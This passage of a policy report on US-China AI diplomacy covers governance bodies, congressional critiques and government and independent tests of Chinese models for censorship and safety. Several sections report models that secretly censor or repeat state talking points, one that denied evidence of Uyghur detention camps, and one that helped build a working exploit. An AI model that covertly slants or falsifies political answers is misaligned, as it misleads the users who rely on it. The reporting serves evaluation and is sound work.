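On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In New Delhi nine months earlier, by contrast, Kratsios had complained that a focus on safety held countries back. The technology had changed in the meantime, and in May Bessent had pointed to a sudden jump in capability with Anthropic's Mythos model. Trump later signed an order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for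 security review before release.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond Biden's understanding with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the claim rests on Bessent's account in a television interview. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged coordination in more general terms to keep AI under human control. China's foreign ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

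Despite the talks, the administration continued to oppose global governance and impose new restrictions on China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent said America's technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

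Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators believed Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after 28 countries joined China in signing the WAICO agreement. The signing is unlikely to have prompted the talks, since Trump and Xi had agreed to them two months earlier.

### Is Washington ceding the field?

American critics worry that the United States is leaving international institutions to China. CSIS argues that the US rejection of the UN dialogue reinforced a "leadership vacuum that China appears ready to fill". Rules made by international consensus would dilute American influence, and China can win goodwill among developing countries simply by supporting a process that gives them a seat. CSIS concedes that the US absence also weakens the UN dialogue, because governing AI is difficult without the country that leads in it.

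The administration argues that if other countries use American chips and models, American standards will spread with them, whatever the UN decides. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. He thought countries would gain more from that technology than from joining symbolic efforts.

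This is a reasonable answer where market share decides the outcome, as it often does with software. It is weaker for standards written by international bodies, because a delegation that stays away cannot object to a draft. The White House seemed to accept this when it used the US plan to direct the State and Commerce departments to advocate in those bodies. The American absence has also been only partial, since a White House adviser spoke at the UN dialogue's first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. China has filled only part of the gap left by the United States, as no G7 or EU country has yet joined WAICO.

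A related criticism is that Washington wants customers but calls them partners. The US plan lends support to this criticism because it aims to "drive adoption" of American systems and standards worldwide through export deals that meet US-approved security requirements. In New Delhi, Kratsios denied that the US wants to impose global standards or lock buyers in. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies' data centers. He also announced financing for developing countries, a program to include partners' own companies in the American stack, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help governments use AI.

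These offers could greatly help a country that lacks money and engineers. But a government that owns its data center will still need new chips every few years, and the United States decides who may buy the best ones. The draft letter would have made this dependence more obvious by attaching a condition about China. Buyers would be similarly dependent on Chinese suppliers, including any they found through WAICO.

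## The charge that China's AI diplomacy masks authoritarian control

Besides warning that Chinese technology could create dependence, critics in Washington argue that China wins influence abroad by talking about inclusion and sovereignty, while the AI it builds serves censorship and surveillance. In Congress, critics mostly talk about the censorship and surveillance and say little about the GAIGI, China's action plan or WAICO.

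### What members, witnesses and advisers have said

A Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee held a hearing on 2 December 2025 titled *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. One witness was Tarun Chhabra, who had led Biden's delegation to the Geneva talks and now ran national security policy at Anthropic, an American AI company. In his written statement, Chhabra (2025) said the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had set out a vision for AI governance built on state surveillance and control, with individual rights subordinate to the party's interests. He pointed to social credit systems, mass surveillance in the Xinjiang region and exports of authoritarian technology.

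The GAIGI does not contain such a vision, and Chhabra mentions neither it nor WAICO, although both were public when he testified. He seems to have been describing how the party governs at home. His employer sells models that compete with Chinese ones, and he proposed voluntary "trusted AI" standards that he expected to strengthen the preference for American models. This commercial interest is a reason to check his claims, though Xinjiang's surveillance is well documented. Another witness, Gregory Allen (2025) of CSIS, had taken part in government talks with China's military on AI, but his testimony was about chips and export controls.

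The House Select Committee on China has focused on products. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), published three months before China proposed WAICO, it called the Chinese company DeepSeek a "profound threat". It said that DeepSeek's chatbot sends data to China and that the underlying model secretly censors and manipulates information to comply with Chinese law.

John Moolenaar, who chairs that committee, and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, made a wider argument in a joint report on 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report covers American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove from American networks. They argue that a company adopting a model also takes in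 its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that those developers increasingly answer to Beijing. The House Select Committee on China gave its press release a blunter title, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*.

The chairmen have some evidence that China's openness has a strategic purpose. China's State Council, or cabinet, ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote approvingly of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". But the US plan also aims to make other countries rely on one supplier's technology. None of the chairmen's five findings is about the GAIGI or WAICO, and their argument does not depend on either.

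The USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, has mostly studied data and industry. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from its research working group, argues that open models help China collect industrial data from its factories, so chip controls may not stop China from gaining an advantage. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November, has chapters on how China turns data into "assets and ammunition" and on its "bid to control the AI stack". None of the ten chapter titles mentions AI governance or WAICO.

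The charge depends on connecting what Chinese AI does with what Chinese diplomats propose, and the congressional documents do not connect them. Commentators outside Congress have attacked the diplomacy more directly. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), by Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk, for example, begins with a Chinese vice minister's appearance at a UN meeting that May.

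### Do Chinese models carry censorship abroad?

China censors AI at home. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban output that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The Indian news agency IANS (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Models Face Global Trust Deficit Due to Censorship* that DeepSeek's R1 model refused about 85% of politically sensitive prompts.

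These rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require companies to censor models offered abroad. But training a separate model for export costs money, and if a company releases the same model everywhere, it will avoid the topics it was trained to avoid in China when people use it abroad.

Chinese developers also test their models on politics. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes two common Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CMMLU, on which DeepSeek, Tencent and others report scores in the 80s or 90s. C-Eval's creators say they wanted to correct the bias of English-language tests toward the countries they come from. A high score is weak evidence of loyalty, since a model that gives the official answer on a test may not give it unprompted.

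In the US plan, the Trump administration ordered its own tests, telling the Commerce Department to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with CCP talking points and censorship", according to a passage quoted in Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 25*. The State and Commerce Departments put a standard set of questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English, according to a government memo described in Profit's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models*.

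CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published its first results in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The political part of the test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives in their answers as the American ones.

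*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports the percentages behind "four times", which are smaller than the phrase suggests. CAISI repeated the evaluation that December with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The table gives the share of CCP talking points that each model repeated.

| Model | In English | In Chinese | Test |
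| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% | September 2025 |
| American comparison models | 2–3% | 2–3% | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | About 26% | December 2025, with more questions |

CAISI added questions and talking points for the second test, so the two sets of results cannot be compared to tell whether Kimi is more censored than DeepSeek V3.1. The December test also included GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and two versions of DeepSeek R1. In that test, CAISI found Kimi about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

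The amount of censorship depends heavily on the language used. CAISI found little when it tested Kimi in Spanish and Arabic, one of which is an official language in at least six of the countries that signed the WAICO agreement. On this evidence, a student using Kimi in Spanish in Nicaragua or in Arabic in Algeria would encounter much less of the party line than someone using it in Chinese in Singapore.

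The tests have other limits. CAISI decided which claims counted as CCP talking points, and the government that ordered the tests was competing with China. The score counts the claims a model repeats, so a model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would presumably score well despite being censored. But CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models on its own machines, so the answers came from the models themselves and not from filters on DeepSeek's website.

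CAISI has since shifted its attention away from censorship. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards. CAISI and its British counterpart also assessed a later Kimi model in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The shift probably reflects growing alarm about cyberattacks, but it means that CAISI's figures on talking points describe models that are now more than a year old.

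Other researchers have partly filled the gap, with mixed results:

- **Other countries' politics:** The Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked Chinese models about sensitive topics in other countries. In *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, it reports that Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about one in three answers and DeepSeek in about one in four. The share of answers with significant CCP framing rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin.
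- **Balanced answers:** The German company Aleph Alpha tested 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers on only 17% to 41% of them, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).
- **Chatbots:** In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, testers who put more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots got almost identical results in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. This conflicts with CAISI's finding on language, perhaps because chatbot services add their own filters to the underlying model.
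- **Criticism of Beijing:** Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of questions to Chinese, American and other models and concluded that the picture was "complicated". Asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the evidence.

The last result is hard to reconcile with the view of the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) that ideological alignment with the CCP is "deepening with every new model". One frank answer suggests that the trend has exceptions but does not refute it.

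Some of the bias comes from the training text, not from China's rules for AI companies. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, also gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Chinese state media supply much of the Chinese text online, and any model trained on it will absorb some of its claims. But this cannot explain all of the gap that CAISI measured, because the American models it tested scored only 2% to 3%.

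Developers can change an open-weight model, so foreign users may not have to accept its politics. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. A second model, trained on the first one's output, acknowledged the detentions. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove the party's guidance from Chinese models. Even if removal is possible, a small company that wants a cheap customer service bot has little reason to attempt it.

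Chinese models therefore censor answers abroad as well, though unevenly and most heavily in Chinese. The link to China's diplomacy is weaker, because companies around the world downloaded these models before WAICO existed. WAICO could spread them further if it matches poor countries with Chinese suppliers. A government that adopts one for schools or public services would have good reason to test it first in its own languages.

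### Facial recognition standards at the ITU

In the US plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This dispute is older than the GAIGI. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, from leaked documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards at the ITU for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted exports to Dahua, a camera maker, over abuses in Xinjiang.

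The ITU has adopted standards on "intelligent visual surveillance", including a set of requirements in 2015 and later a system architecture. There is good evidence that Chinese companies tried to shape these standards, but it is less clear how much of their facial recognition proposals ended up in the final texts. Those texts are public, but company drafts generally circulate only among ITU members, so outsiders cannot easily trace a clause to the company that wrote it.

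The stakes are also easy to exaggerate. ITU standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, and they don't authorize the police to track anyone. ANSI, the American standards institute, provides the secretariat for the joint ISO and IEC committee that does much of the technical work on face images and accuracy testing. But countries with few engineers of their own often adopt ITU standards wholesale. If a standard treats tracking people across cameras as a normal feature, cities may buy that capability without debating it.

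### Whom the sovereignty principle protects

The GAIGI's sovereignty principle treats every government's social system as its own business, which gives China a diplomatic argument for dismissing foreign criticism of surveillance in Xinjiang as interference. China does not need the principle to censor chatbots at home, since its own laws already allow that.

The principle would protect China's surveillance and intelligence laws. The 2021 privacy law allows cameras and identification equipment in public places where public security requires them. Rules that took effect in June 2025 bar businesses from making face scans the only way for customers to verify their identity, but they restrict shops and landlords far more than the police. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Chhabra cites that law to argue that Chinese companies'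 foreign subsidiaries cannot be trusted with American models.

But many developing countries have their own reasons to want sovereignty over AI. They fear that a few foreign companies will control the AI they rely on, collect their citizens' data and neglect their languages. WAICO's founding members include Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, which hold competitive elections and trade heavily with the United States, though a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *China’s AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*, calls the founders "unfriendly countries". India also wants its own AI industry, but the piece notes that it stayed out, so a government can evidently want control over AI without wanting to join China's organization.

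The Trump administration itself treats the demand for AI sovereignty as genuine. Kratsios offered "real AI sovereignty" at the New Delhi summit, which would have made little sense if China had created the demand.

The GAIGI gives sovereignty to states and does not distinguish between their reasons for using it. A government could invoke the same paragraph to require a chatbot in Wolof or to ban one that criticizes the president. The GAIGI gives citizens no comparable provision to invoke against their own government. Magliveras's analysis of the WAICO agreement mentions no safeguard for free expression either.

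### Is China sincere about safety?

China's safety language is arguably more than a cover. The party has strong reasons of its own to fear AI it cannot control, and official Chinese guidance from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks. Chinese institutes also test Chinese models and publish unflattering results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government-backed institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium; the other two presumably did worse.

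Outsiders cannot easily check this work, because CAICT anonymizes most of its results. Chhabra told the Senate that leading Chinese labs, unlike most of their big American competitors, do not routinely publish details of tests for misaligned behavior. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (now Z.ai) released in June 2026, were mixed. The model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks and resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build a working exploit, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did.

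Chinese officials could sincerely worry about engineered viruses and also want to stop chatbots from discussing Tiananmen, so sincerity about safety would not disprove the charge of censorship. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulators treat forbidden political speech as an AI risk, alongside discrimination and privacy violations. An agreement with China on "AI safety" is therefore useful to American negotiators only if it specifies which risks it covers.

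Beijing replies that Americans are smearing a competitor. When several governments restricted DeepSeek in February 2025, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and he objected to politicizing trade and technology. The China Daily editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) accused Washington of blaming China while "distilling" Chinese models, or training new models on their output. The House chairmen accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models.

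Chinese media also direct this complaint at Congress's advisers. After the USCC published a report in August 2026 on China's use of data, the news site Guancha called the commission hawkish and accused it of hype. It also quoted the analyst Denis Simon, who said Beijing regards the USCC as "a policy actor" rather than a neutral fact-finder. Commissioners had visited China weeks earlier, for the first time in seven years, and their vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained that they could not get many of the meetings they wanted.

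Beijing's complaint about politics has some basis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's DeepSeek results to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI has also published findings favorable to Chinese companies. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that Kimi was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic, a finding it could have omitted if it only wanted to discredit China.
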